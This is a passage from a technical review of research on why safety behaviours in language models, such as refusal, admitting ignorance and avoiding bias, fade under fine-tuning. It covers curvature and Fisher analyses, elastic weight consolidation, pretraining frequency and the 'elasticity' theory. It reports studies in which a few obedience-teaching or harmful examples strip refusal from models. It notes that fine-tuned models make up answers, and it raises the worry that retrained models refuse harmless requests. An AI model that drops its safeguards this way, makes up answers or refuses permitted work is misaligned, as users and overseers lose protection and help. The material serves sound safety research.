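Refusal returns quickly with retraining. In the models that Guo and colleagues had fine-tuned on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples reduced the harmful-answer rate to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Zheng and colleagues lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score from 100% to 0% with ten examples written to make it fully obedient, then raised it to about 99% with ten refusals. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports recovery with a single safety example after fine-tuning on harmful data, and similar results when different models wrote the example.

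Ten examples may be enough to teach refusal from scratch, because a pretrained model already knows how to continue a refusal and may only need to learn when to start one. Testing this would require giving the same ten examples to a model that has never had alignment training, and Guo and colleagues report no such comparison. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) includes this kind of control for facts, and finds that forgotten facts return faster than matched facts the model never learned. The advantage is largest at first and disappears as both groups approach full recall. Quick relearning can therefore be evidence of a surviving memory, but only if it is faster than learning comparable material for the first time.

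Another problem is that retraining can supply the answers being tested. Zheng and colleagues' biographies avoid this. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a study of deliberately removing knowledge from models, takes the same precaution by leaving the test answers out of its retraining text. This is difficult for refusal, because an example of refusing to help with fraud can also teach a model to refuse malware requests. Ten refusals might teach it to refuse everything, which would produce a harmful-answer rate of 0%. Guo and colleagues found that general test scores mostly held up after recovery, but they don't report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests.

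A behaviour can also disappear completely when only part of the underlying memory has been erased. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examined facts that a model could no longer give in answer to any test question. Statements of these facts had kept about 69% of the log-probability they gained when the model learned them.

The evidence on refusal fits two accounts, and in both, the part vulnerable to fine-tuning is the link that alignment training makes between recognising harm and producing refusal phrases. Fine-tuning may outweigh this link without removing it, or it may destroy the link and leave only the recognition of harm and the refusal phrases learned in pretraining.

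### Honesty and bias

Research on admitting ignorance partly tests whether this account holds for behaviours other than refusal. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and found that it then made up answers more often. Probes trained on the original model could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned one. Training on examples of "I don't know" restored much of the honesty score within 60 updates. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model could still recognise what it did and didn't know but had stopped expressing it.

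The fuller results make the quick recovery less convincing. The table averages five honesty tests. F1 rises when a model declines unanswerable questions and falls when it declines answerable ones, but a model that declines everything still scores 67 if half the questions are unanswerable. The refusal gap is the share of unanswerable questions declined minus the share of answerable ones declined.

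| Model | F1 | Refusal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on HotpotQA | 52.0 | 31.1 |
| After retraining on "I don't know" examples | 70.6 | 33.4 |
| After restoring selected neurons | 72.8 | 42.6 |

Retraining raised F1 by nearly 19 points but the gap by only about two, so the model had mostly become more willing to say "I don't know" to any question. Restoring selected neurons to their original values is better evidence that the behaviour was suppressed, because it widened the gap without further training. Shi and colleagues say this repair recovered 33.25% of the lost honesty across all their experiments, which leaves most of the loss unexplained.

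Like a refusal, "I don't know" is a stock reply, so findings on honesty don't show what happens to behaviours that lack one. Avoiding stereotypes in a story or a job reference, for example, depends on choices throughout the text. There seems to be no comparable study of bias. Researchers could start by protecting the first five tokens of each reply during fine-tuning and measuring refusal, honesty and bias in the same model. If shallow alignment explains all three losses, this protection should reduce all of them. If it explains only the loss of stock replies, bias in longer answers should change as much as it does without the protection.

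A behaviour with no stock opening does not seem more likely to survive fine-tuning. Discretion has none, since an assistant can reveal a private detail in the middle of an otherwise ordinary email. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, this kind of discretion declined sharply while refusal of malicious tasks hardly changed. A short link to the answer may explain why refusal is fragile, but it does not mean that refusal is lost first.

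## Does the curvature of the loss predict what is forgotten?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which damages some behaviours more than others. A behaviour's loss is the average of −log p over the answers the behaviour calls for, such as refusals, so it rises as those answers become less probable. Curvature measures how steeply this loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Researchers can measure it before fine-tuning starts, which makes it a natural candidate for predicting which behaviours will be forgotten first. But the damage also depends on how far the new data moves the weights and in which direction.

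### How movement becomes loss

Suppose alignment training leaves the weights at θ and fine-tuning changes them by Δ. If Δ is small, a Taylor expansion gives the behaviour's new loss as

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of curvatures. If alignment training reached a minimum, the slope is zero and only the last term remains:

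rise in loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

H has a row and a column for every weight, but it is easier to interpret through its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, each with its own curvature λ. An update that moves a distance a along one of these directions contributes ½λa² to the rise in loss, and the total rise is the sum of these contributions. Each contribution is proportional to the curvature and to the square of the distance, so moving twice as far quadruples it.

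| Behaviour | Curvature | Movement along the sensitive direction | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.01 | ½ × 100 × 0.01² = 0.005 |
| B | 10 | 0.1 | ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05 |

B has a tenth of A's curvature, but it loses ten times as much because the update moves ten times further along its sensitive direction. Ranking the two by curvature would wrongly predict that A is forgotten more.

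The two-weight model of refusal illustrates the formula. The loss for harmful requests, (1 − u − v)², has a curvature of 4 in the direction where u and v rise together, and none in the direction where one rises as much as the other falls. Fine-tuning lowered u from 0.5 to 0 and did not change v, so half of the squared movement was in the flat direction and did not affect the loss. The formula gives a rise in loss of 0.25, which is exactly the squared error of a refusal score that has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

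Real models may not fully meet the formula's conditions. If developers train a model for something else after safety training, the slope of its refusal loss may not be zero. With a slope of 1, a movement of 0.01 could add 0.01 to the loss, twice as much as curvature adds for behaviour A.

The same rise in loss could also make one behaviour visibly fail and leave another intact. A rise of 0.05 multiplies the probability of refusing by about 0.95. A model that always picks the likelier response still refuses if that probability falls from 98% to 93%, but complies if it falls from 52% to 49.5%.

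### The Fisher matrix and elastic weight consolidation

For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 quintillion entries. Researchers often use the Fisher information matrix in its place:

F = average of ∇log p(y | x) × ∇log p(y | x)ᵀ

where x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the model, and ∇ takes the slope with respect to every weight. F is the curvature of the KL divergence between the original model and a slightly altered one. It needs only first derivatives, and near a minimum that fits the data well it matches the curvature of the loss. The full matrix is still too expensive for language models, as *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes, so researchers approximate it, for instance by keeping only the diagonal, which has one number per weight.

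Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used the diagonal to reduce forgetting. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), trains on the new task with an added penalty:

L = L_new + Σ (s/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The penalty pulls each weight θᵢ back towards its old value θᵢ*. The pull is stronger the further the weight has moved and the larger its Fisher value Fᵢ, and s sets the overall strength.

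"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" tested EWC on a series of tasks made by scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits in different ways. Ordinary training forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to all weights equally preserved more of them but left too little freedom to learn new tasks, while EWC retained the earlier tasks and learned the new ones. On ten Atari games, scored so that 10 means at least human level on every game, ordinary training never got above 1 because it never learned to play more than one game, while EWC learned several.

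In the two-weight model, keeping only the diagonal stops training from reaching the right solution. Both weights have the same diagonal curvature, so EWC pulls both towards 0.5. With s = 1, u settles at 0.25, and the model's refusal score is 0.75 for harmful requests and 0.25 for harmless ones. With the full matrix, the penalty would allow v to rise as u falls, and training would reach u = 0 and v = 1, which gives the right refusal score for both kinds of request.

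Recent methods apply the same idea to language models. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) penalises movement in directions with high Fisher curvature for alignment, and *CrispEdit* (2026) confines edits to directions where the curvature for existing capabilities is low. Both use curvature to decide which weights or directions to protect, so even when they work, they don't show that curvature can rank behaviours by how much each will be forgotten.

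### A strong correlation from six tasks

Ung and colleagues came closer to testing a ranking. Before each second task, they measured ρ, the largest eigenvalue of H for the first task. No direction is steeper than ρ, so

½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½ ρ ‖Δ‖²

where ‖Δ‖ is the total distance the weights move. They estimated ρ from 50 training examples with power iteration, which multiplies a vector by H repeatedly until it points in the steepest direction. This never requires writing out H itself.

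Ung and colleagues found much sharper minima after BBQ and ToxiGenQA than after the three ordinary tasks, but not after SaFeRDialogues. When they regressed the average forgetting of each first task on its curvature, curvature accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85, p ≤ 0.01).

That regression seems to have only six data points, one for each task. An R² of 0.85 from six points gives a p-value of about 0.009, which fits the reported figure, but the 95% interval for R² runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.98. Most of the variation also comes from two tasks. Average forgetting was 34.6 points for BBQ and 16.3 for ToxiGenQA, but less than 6 for each of the other four.

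The most interesting result in this experiment is that the order in which BBQ and ToxiGenQA were forgotten depended on the new task. Curvature could not have predicted this. Each safety task has only one curvature, which implies the same order for every new task, so the prediction would have been wrong for at least one of them.

Ung and colleagues also varied the learning rate of the first task. Earlier research had found that a higher rate leads to flatter minima and less forgetting. Here, higher rates reduced forgetting of BBQ and SaFeRDialogues but increased forgetting of ToxiGenQA. This may be because the model had not properly learned ToxiGenQA at the lowest rate, where its accuracy was 73%, compared with about 90% at the higher rates.

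### Direction matters more than distance

The bound that Ung and colleagues used assumes the worst case, in which the whole update lies along the direction of highest curvature. Suppose a model has a billion weights, 100 directions have a curvature of 100, and the rest are flat. For an update of length 1, the bound on the rise in loss is 50. If the update points in a random direction, the expected rise is only 0.000005, because almost all of the update lies in the flat directions. The direction of the update can therefore affect the loss far more than a tenfold gap in curvature between two behaviours.

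*MixSD* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts, separated direction from distance in three Qwen3 models. Its alignment ratio divides the average curvature along the actual update by the average over all directions:

R = (ΔᵀFΔ / ‖Δ‖²) / (trace of F / number of weights)

A ratio above 1 means the update is weighted towards sensitive directions. The table shows how closely each measure correlated with forgetting on five tests of maths, coding and knowledge, over about 40 checkpoints per model.

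| Model | Squared distance moved | Alignment ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 4B | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 8B | 0.10 | 0.57 |

Distance barely predicted forgetting, while the alignment ratio predicted it moderately well in two models and well in the third. Both measures can be computed only after the update is finished, and the researchers tested general abilities rather than safety. They also estimated F from the same five tests that they used to measure forgetting. This would help predict the order in which safety behaviours are forgotten, since each could have its own F, but the paper averages all five tests together.

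### Can training curve into sensitive directions?

If new data has little to do with safety, its gradient might be expected to miss the sensitive directions, just as a random update would. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this protection does not last. Their theory has three conditions for each safety skill:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** almost all of the skill's curvature lies in a few directions.
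- **Initial orthogonality:** at the start, the new task's gradient has almost no component in those directions.
- **Curvature coupling:** as the weights move, the gradient turns towards those directions, at a rate of at least γ.

A model with two weights, z and w, shows what happens. Suppose the safety skill depends only on w, with a loss of ½λw², and the new task's loss is −z − kzw. Both weights start at zero, where the new task's gradient involves only z. As training increases z, a slope along w appears. After a short time t, z is about t and w is about ½kt². The safety loss has then risen by

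½ λ (½ k t²)² = λk²t⁴/8

Springer and colleagues conclude that the loss grows at least in proportion to γ²t⁴ early in training, so doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16. This would explain why safety can seem stable at first and then deteriorate quickly.

The theorem assumes that the aligned model already gives ideal answers for every skill, though an appendix replaces this assumption with a weaker condition on the loss near the starting point. The theorem also describes continuous gradient descent, whereas real training takes separate steps on small batches of examples, usually with an optimiser that rescales the gradient.

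The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error term proportional to t³ from the t⁴ term, but t³ is ten times t⁴ at t = 0.1, and the ratio grows as t shrinks. Unless the error happens to be very small, the lower bound is negative early in training and so doesn't guarantee any damage. The z and w example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. The fourth-power law may still hold in real models, but the paper's experiments don't test it because they compare finished models rather than tracking the loss over time.

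The experiments also don't measure the second and third conditions, and it matters for prediction which of them real fine-tuning meets. In the earlier two-weight model of refusal, the new task's gradient points partly along the sensitive direction from the start, so damage begins at once and grows with t². A forecaster could detect that danger from the first gradient. If the gradient instead starts out perpendicular to the sensitive direction and turns towards it later, a forecaster who relied on the first gradient would wrongly conclude that the behaviour was safe.

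Springer and colleagues did examine the first condition. They calculated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing the gradients for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers, and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so most of the 4,096 directions would look flat for any kind of behaviour. The steep drop among the largest eigenvalues is better evidence, although they don't compare it with the drop for an ordinary skill.

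### The overlap score

To test the theory on real fine-tunes, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the compressed weight changes. This score is twice the second-order estimate of the damage. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Dataset | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
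|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School maths | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with full compliance | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

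In full fine-tuning, the overlap score was much higher for the two bad-advice datasets and the openly harmful one than for the first three datasets, which are benign. Other researchers had picked the selected Alpaca examples because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. These examples made Llama about as harmful as the bad advice did, but their overlap score was not clearly higher than those of the benign datasets.

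That exception matters because the selected Alpaca examples are the only dataset that looks harmless but still does severe damage to Llama, and the score did not predict this. The financial and medical datasets contain harmful answers, so a developer could reject them by reading them. School maths is another awkward case for the score, because it made Qwen almost as harmful as risky financial advice did (3.42 against 3.78), although Springer and colleagues report substantially lower overlap for benign datasets.

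Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness in either model. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which would make a Fisher matrix measured beforehand less relevant. They also suggest that LoRA strengthens the curvature coupling, which the score leaves out. They test neither explanation. Two of the LoRA runs on Llama ended slightly below the original model's harmfulness, so the damage is less inevitable than the theory implies.

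Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment. It could serve that purpose, but it can't predict forgetting before fine-tuning because it requires the finished weight change. It also compares datasets by their effect on overall safety, not behaviours within one model. The theory would allow a comparison of behaviours, because it gives each skill its own Fisher matrix. Researchers could apply one weight change to separate matrices for refusal, honesty and bias, and check whether the three scores match the order in which the behaviours are forgotten.

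### Is refusal sharp or flat?

Ung et al. and Springer et al. both associate safety with sharp curvature. Guo et al. report measurements that appear at first to disagree. They estimated curvature from 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and compared it with curvature for 100 science questions paired with correct answers.

In the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest curvature eigenvalue accounted for 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27.1% for science. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 71.8% and 22.3%. Guo and colleagues also measured a version trained on 10,000 extra safety examples. Its largest safety eigenvalue was about a hundred times smaller in most layers, so the extra alignment seemed to make the loss for refusal much flatter. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, curvature kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one component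 of the last layer. In the science control, curvature in the same component rose only 1.2-fold.

Concentration and sharpness are different properties, which removes part of the contradiction. Eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 1 are as concentrated as eigenvalues of 1, 0.01 and 0.01, but a hundred times sharper. Safety can therefore depend on a few directions even if its loss is flat. The concentration may also come from wording. Refusals tend to resemble one another, while answers to science questions vary, so the gradients for refusals would tend to line up regardless of their connection with safety. According to *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), Merullo and colleagues found reasoning-like structure in a language model's steepest directions and memorised examples in flatter ones. This fits the idea that steep directions carry patterns shared by many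 examples.

The hundredfold flattening is harder to interpret because Guo and colleagues used the empirical Fisher, which takes y from the dataset instead of sampling it from the model. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture curvature. It approaches the true Fisher only under conditions that they think practical models are unlikely to meet.

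If a model refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a score, the true curvature with respect to z is p(1 − p). When every answer in the dataset is a refusal, the empirical Fisher is (1 − p)².

| Probability of refusing | True curvature | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 96.7% | 0.032 | 0.0011 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

Raising the probability from 90% to 99% cuts the empirical Fisher a hundredfold but the true curvature only ninefold. The prompts came from the alignment training set, so the extra training would have made these refusals more probable. Conversely, a fall from 99% to 96.7% would raise the empirical Fisher elevenfold, so some of the late-layer rise might be a result of refusals becoming less likely, rather than a cause. This doesn't explain why the middle layers kept flattening while the last layer sharpened, so there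 may also be a real change in which layers refusal is most sensitive to.

Even if the flattening is real, it gave little protection. Benign fine-tuning raised the harmful-answer rate nearly as much in the version with extra alignment as in the original. For the same weight movement, a hundredfold fall in curvature should cut the rise in loss a hundredfold. The harmful-answer rate and the loss are different measures, and the two models' weights may have moved differently, but anyone forecasting from curvature would have expected a much more durable model.

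Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning hardly changes the shape of the loss. They shifted the weights of Llama-3-8B in two chosen directions, before and after benign fine-tuning, and mapped the loss on a 20 by 20 grid. The pattern of curvature differed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the regions responsible for safety largely intact.

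This does not refute the late-layer rise that Guo and colleagues found. Bach and colleagues compared the two maps by correlation, which ignores scale, so an elevenfold rise everywhere on the grid would not affect the result. Their loss also measures how well the model predicts the harmful text, not how likely it is to refuse. A model could stop refusing while its predictions of that text stayed much the same.

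### Turning curvature into a forecast

A forecast of the order has to replace the finished update with something available beforehand. The simplest choice is the first step of fine-tuning, which moves the weights by −ηg, where η is the step size and g is now the gradient of the new data. For behaviour i, the estimated rise in loss is

½ η² gᵀFᵢg

This calculation doesn't require writing out the matrix. It only requires multiplying the gradient of each safety answer by g to get a single number, then averaging the squares of those numbers. In the two-weight model of refusal, with a step size of 0.1, the corresponding calculation with H gives 0.01, which is the exact squared error after the refusal score falls from 1 to 0.9. As the first section showed, comparing the two tasks' average slopes at the starting score of 1 gives zero, so it doesn't detect this increase in error.

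If the gradient turns during training, the forecast would also have to include the rate at which it starts to turn. Springer and colleagues say this rate is computationally prohibitive to calculate. However, it is the new task's Hessian multiplied by that task's gradient, and Ung and colleagues repeatedly did this type of multiplication on a model with 7 billion weights. Calculating the rate therefore seems feasible, though finding the sensitive directions for each behaviour would take more work.

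An estimate that is accurate for small weight changes may not predict forgetting. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) built a local model of how small weight changes affect individual facts. In LoRA fine-tuning of models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the predicted and measured effects of small changes had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. Yet five forecasts of forgetting based on the local model failed on new data. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to validate the local model. They also proved that two systems can behave identically near the starting point and still have completely different chances of forgetting later.

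Su and Zhang had more success with a cautious bound on the probability of forgetting. It held in all 112 conditions they tested, but it covers only facts whose sensitivity changes little during the run compared with their distance from being forgotten. Their local model is first-order, so it omits curvature. The second-order estimate includes curvature but is also local, so it does not show what happens far from the starting weights. Curvature is therefore more likely to predict which behaviour starts to weaken first than which has weakened most by the end of a long fine-tune.

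## Are behaviours with more support in pretraining kept longer?

Pretraining uses far more text than alignment training. If fine-tuning moves a model back towards what it learned in pretraining, safety behaviours that pretraining text already supports should last longer than those learned almost entirely in alignment training. A developer could then rank behaviours by their pretraining support before fine-tuning begins.

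### Three things called frequency

"Support" could refer to any of three quantities.

| Quantity | Example | What a forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the concept | How often pretraining text mentions phishing emails | The pretraining text |
| Frequency of the desired response | How often that text shows someone refusing to write one | The pretraining text |
| Likelihood of the desired response | How probable the pretrained model finds a refusal after such a request | The pretrained model |

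Researchers usually express likelihood as perplexity. For a response of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | request and earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

A behaviour can score high on one of these quantities and low on another. News reports and security guides often mention phishing, but they rarely show anyone asking for a phishing email and being refused. The refusal may still be fairly likely, because a model can generalise from refusals of other requests. For bias, more pretraining text about a social group could even do harm, because it may also contain more stereotypes about that group.

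### What frequency does for facts

Most of the evidence on frequency concerns facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied about two dozen relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they tested whether a single linear formula could stand in for the model's own computation:

o ≈ Ws + b

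Here s is the activation pattern for the subject (Miles Davis) in a middle layer, and o is the final pattern, from which the model predicts the object (the trumpet). They estimated W and b from eight examples, then used the formula to edit s so that the model would predict a different instrument. The relation's causality score is the share of edits that worked.

This score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects appeared together in pretraining, but at only 0.66 with the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 with that of the objects alone. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. It made no difference whether the pairs reached that count early or late in pretraining.

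If safety behaviours work the same way, the relevant count is how often harmful requests and refusals appear together, not how often either appears. But Merullo and colleagues studied facts, not norms of conduct, and they did not fine-tune the models to see which facts were retained. A model can also answer correctly without a linear representation. When given a few examples, the larger OLMo model named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although these pairs had appeared together only about 21 times on average and the causality score was 44%.

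The evidence on whether frequency helps a model keep facts is less encouraging. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, trained three models on updated Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places, some common in pretraining text and some rare. After each training pass, they asked ten questions about each. They counted a person or place as learned when average recall reached 60%, and as forgotten if recall later fell below that. The models repeatedly learned and forgot the common ones, and hardly learned the rare ones.

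Frequency helped the models learn new facts but did not make those facts last. New facts about a well-known person may also have to compete with outdated ones that the model has read many times. Counting only how many facts were forgotten would have made facts about rare names look the most durable, because the models learned fewer of them and so had fewer to forget. A safety behaviour with little support in pretraining could look durable for the same reason if alignment training never fully established it.

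Counts also don't measure how varied the examples are. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented subjects into OLMo's pretraining data ten times, 100 steps apart. Some passages were identical each time and others were paraphrased. The probability the model assigned to the facts rose more at first with identical copies, but the gain faded faster, and the two groups ended at a similar level. An alignment dataset that repeats the same refusal thousands of times may therefore provide less lasting support than its size suggests.

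### Moving alignment data into pretraining

Comparisons between common and rare items can't prove that exposure causes retention, because common items differ from rare ones in other ways. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) controlled exposure directly. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on text about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Some models had also seen between a quarter and all of the music data during pretraining.

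The music training continued until the models stopped improving, and by then they all predicted music text about equally well. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more music in pretraining had forgotten less of it. A forecast based only on test scores before fine-tuning would have missed this difference.

The models with early exposure had also seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every model saw the music data exactly once. Saving all of it for the music stage gave the best performance immediately after that stage. But moving at least some of it into pretraining gave the best performance after the chemistry fine-tune, so the timing of the data matters as well as the amount.

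They explain the result with a network in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights. We can apply this to the two-weight model of refusal by replacing v, the weight that responds only to harmful requests, with a × b. The slope of the error with respect to a is proportional to b, and the slope with respect to b is proportional to a, so if pretraining leaves both at zero, neither can change. Alignment training must then raise u, the weight that harmful and harmless requests share, all the way to 1. Fine-tuning on harmless requests brings u back to 0, and refusal disappears completely.

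Now suppose that pretraining includes some refused harmful requests alongside ordinary ones, and that a and b start slightly above zero. Training on the mixture can reach u = 0 and a × b = 1, which gives the right answer to both kinds of request. Fine-tuning on harmless requests then leaves these values unchanged.

The theory only partly fits safety. It assumes that pretraining without the special data never develops the relevant feature, but probes can separate harmful from harmless requests in pretrained models. Pretraining may instead fail to develop the link from that distinction to a refusal.

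The benefit also appeared in most experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, including one that used Tulu 3, a modern instruction dataset that contains some safety examples. Retention did not noticeably improve when the middle stage used FLAN, an older instruction dataset. All these experiments measured how well the models predicted text, and none counted refusals.

### Are unfamiliar examples forgotten more?

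Feng and colleagues then looked for the same effect in OLMo-2-7B, whose pretrained and SFT versions are both public. They fine-tuned the SFT version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured its loss on 50,000 of the Tulu 3 examples before and after. The less likely an example was under the pretrained model, the more the loss on it rose.

Among examples on which the SFT model had the same loss, the loss rose about four times as much on unfamiliar examples as on familiar ones. The difference is therefore not fully explained by unfamiliar examples being harder for the SFT model. The pattern also held within individual sources of Tulu 3 data, so it did not come only from differences between, say, maths and chat.

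This is the closest any of these studies comes to predicting an order, because it ranks many items within one model using information available before fine-tuning. However, matching the examples by their loss after SFT makes them differ in how much SFT had improved them. The table shows two hypothetical examples, with a fine-tune that undoes a tenth of SFT's improvement on each.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
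|---|---|---|
| Loss in the pretrained model | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Loss after SFT | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Improvement from SFT | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Rise after fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The unfamiliar example's loss rises four times as much, even though the model has kept 90% of the improvement on both. The measured fourfold gap could therefore mean that the model forgot a smaller share of what it had learned about familiar examples, or only that SFT had taught it less about them, so it had less to lose. A forecaster could use the result to predict the total drop in either case, but it doesn't show that familiar behaviours decay more slowly.

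### The elasticity theorem

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a theory that depends on the size of a dataset instead of its familiarity. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since text that a model predicts well can be stored in fewer bits. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ a small fine-tuning dataset. Their theorem concerns what happens as D₃ grows:

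change in fit to D₂ / change in fit to D₁ ∝ size of D₁ / size of D₂

If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, the model's fit to the alignment data should change 10,000 times as fast during further fine-tuning as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weaker spring, which represents the smaller dataset, further. They call the resulting tendency to return to pretrained behaviour elasticity.

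The theorem could also rank safety behaviours, because D₁ and D₂ can stand for a main and a secondary goal of alignment. If a developer used 50,000 examples of refusal and 500 of admitting ignorance, the model's fit to the ignorance examples should change about 100 times as much as its fit to the refusal examples. Anyone with the alignment data could make this forecast by counting the examples of each behaviour.

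The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- The model trains on all three datasets together. In real fine-tuning, the new data comes last and the old data is usually absent.
- The datasets are statistically independent. Real refusals share most of their language with pretraining text.
- The probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common texts and many rare ones, and its parameters are the same for every dataset. Ji and colleagues consider this the theory's main limitation.
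- The fine-tuning dataset is much smaller than the alignment dataset. A customer's dataset may be larger than the set of examples behind a particular safety behaviour.

The direction of the change is also in doubt. The theorem uses a normalised rate, defined as a constant minus the compressed length of the text relative to its original length. A better fit shortens the compressed text, so it should raise this rate. According to the theorem, the rate rises as D₃ grows, which by that definition would mean that the fit improves, but the paper interprets the rise as deterioration. So even if the ratio is right, the theorem as written doesn't establish that fine-tuning damages alignment.

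The paper's experiments provide separate evidence, though they didn't test benign data. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off. In another experiment, they compared versions of TinyLlama saved at different points in pretraining. Safety fell faster at first in versions with more pretraining, as the theorem would suggest.

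However, models trained on more safe answers also lost their safe behaviour faster, although the theorem predicts that behaviour learned from a larger dataset should change less. Ji and colleagues attribute this to these models having moved further from their pretrained behaviour. That is reasonable, but it means the number of alignment examples affects both how far a behaviour can fall and how well it resists, and the theorem describes only the resistance.

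### Stock refusals and responses that address the request

The wording of the alignment data may matter as much as its size. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah et al., 2026) argues that stock refusals are fragile because they are unlikely under the pretrained model and nearly the same for every request. It compares them with "grounded responses" (this section's term), which explain what is wrong with the particular request and suggest something safer.

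They wrote the grounded responses by asking an aligned model to analyse why each request was harmful and respond accordingly. For Llama and Qwen, they first weakened the model's tendency to give stock refusals. Llama's responses averaged 117 words with this step and 36 without it.

They first measured how strongly training on different responses would change the weights of a pretrained Llama-3-8B. For four harmful prompts, they calculated the gradient at the output layer without updating the model.

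| Response | Loss | Size of gradient | Cosine with stock refusal's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Grounded response | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

The pretrained model gave a stock refusal a probability almost as low as that of an unrelated sentence. The refusal's gradient was also eight times larger than that of a grounded response. In a separate test, models learned either a stock refusal or an unrelated sentence almost perfectly within about 100 steps.

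Some of the difference may come from response length. Suppose that the first five tokens of any safe response have a loss of 5 each and later tokens have a loss of 0.5. A 10-token refusal then averages 2.75 per token, while a 150-token explanation averages 0.65, even though their openings are equally unlikely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't separate the effect of length from the effects of likelihood and of how closely a response addresses the request. A large gradient also shows that alignment training has to push the model hard, but it doesn't show how easily later training can undo the result.

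The study tested retention directly by training three pretrained models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones with safe responses, then fine-tuning each model on 10,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The harmful-answer rate below is the share of answers to the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench that scored at least 3 out of 5 for harmfulness. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages over three seeds.

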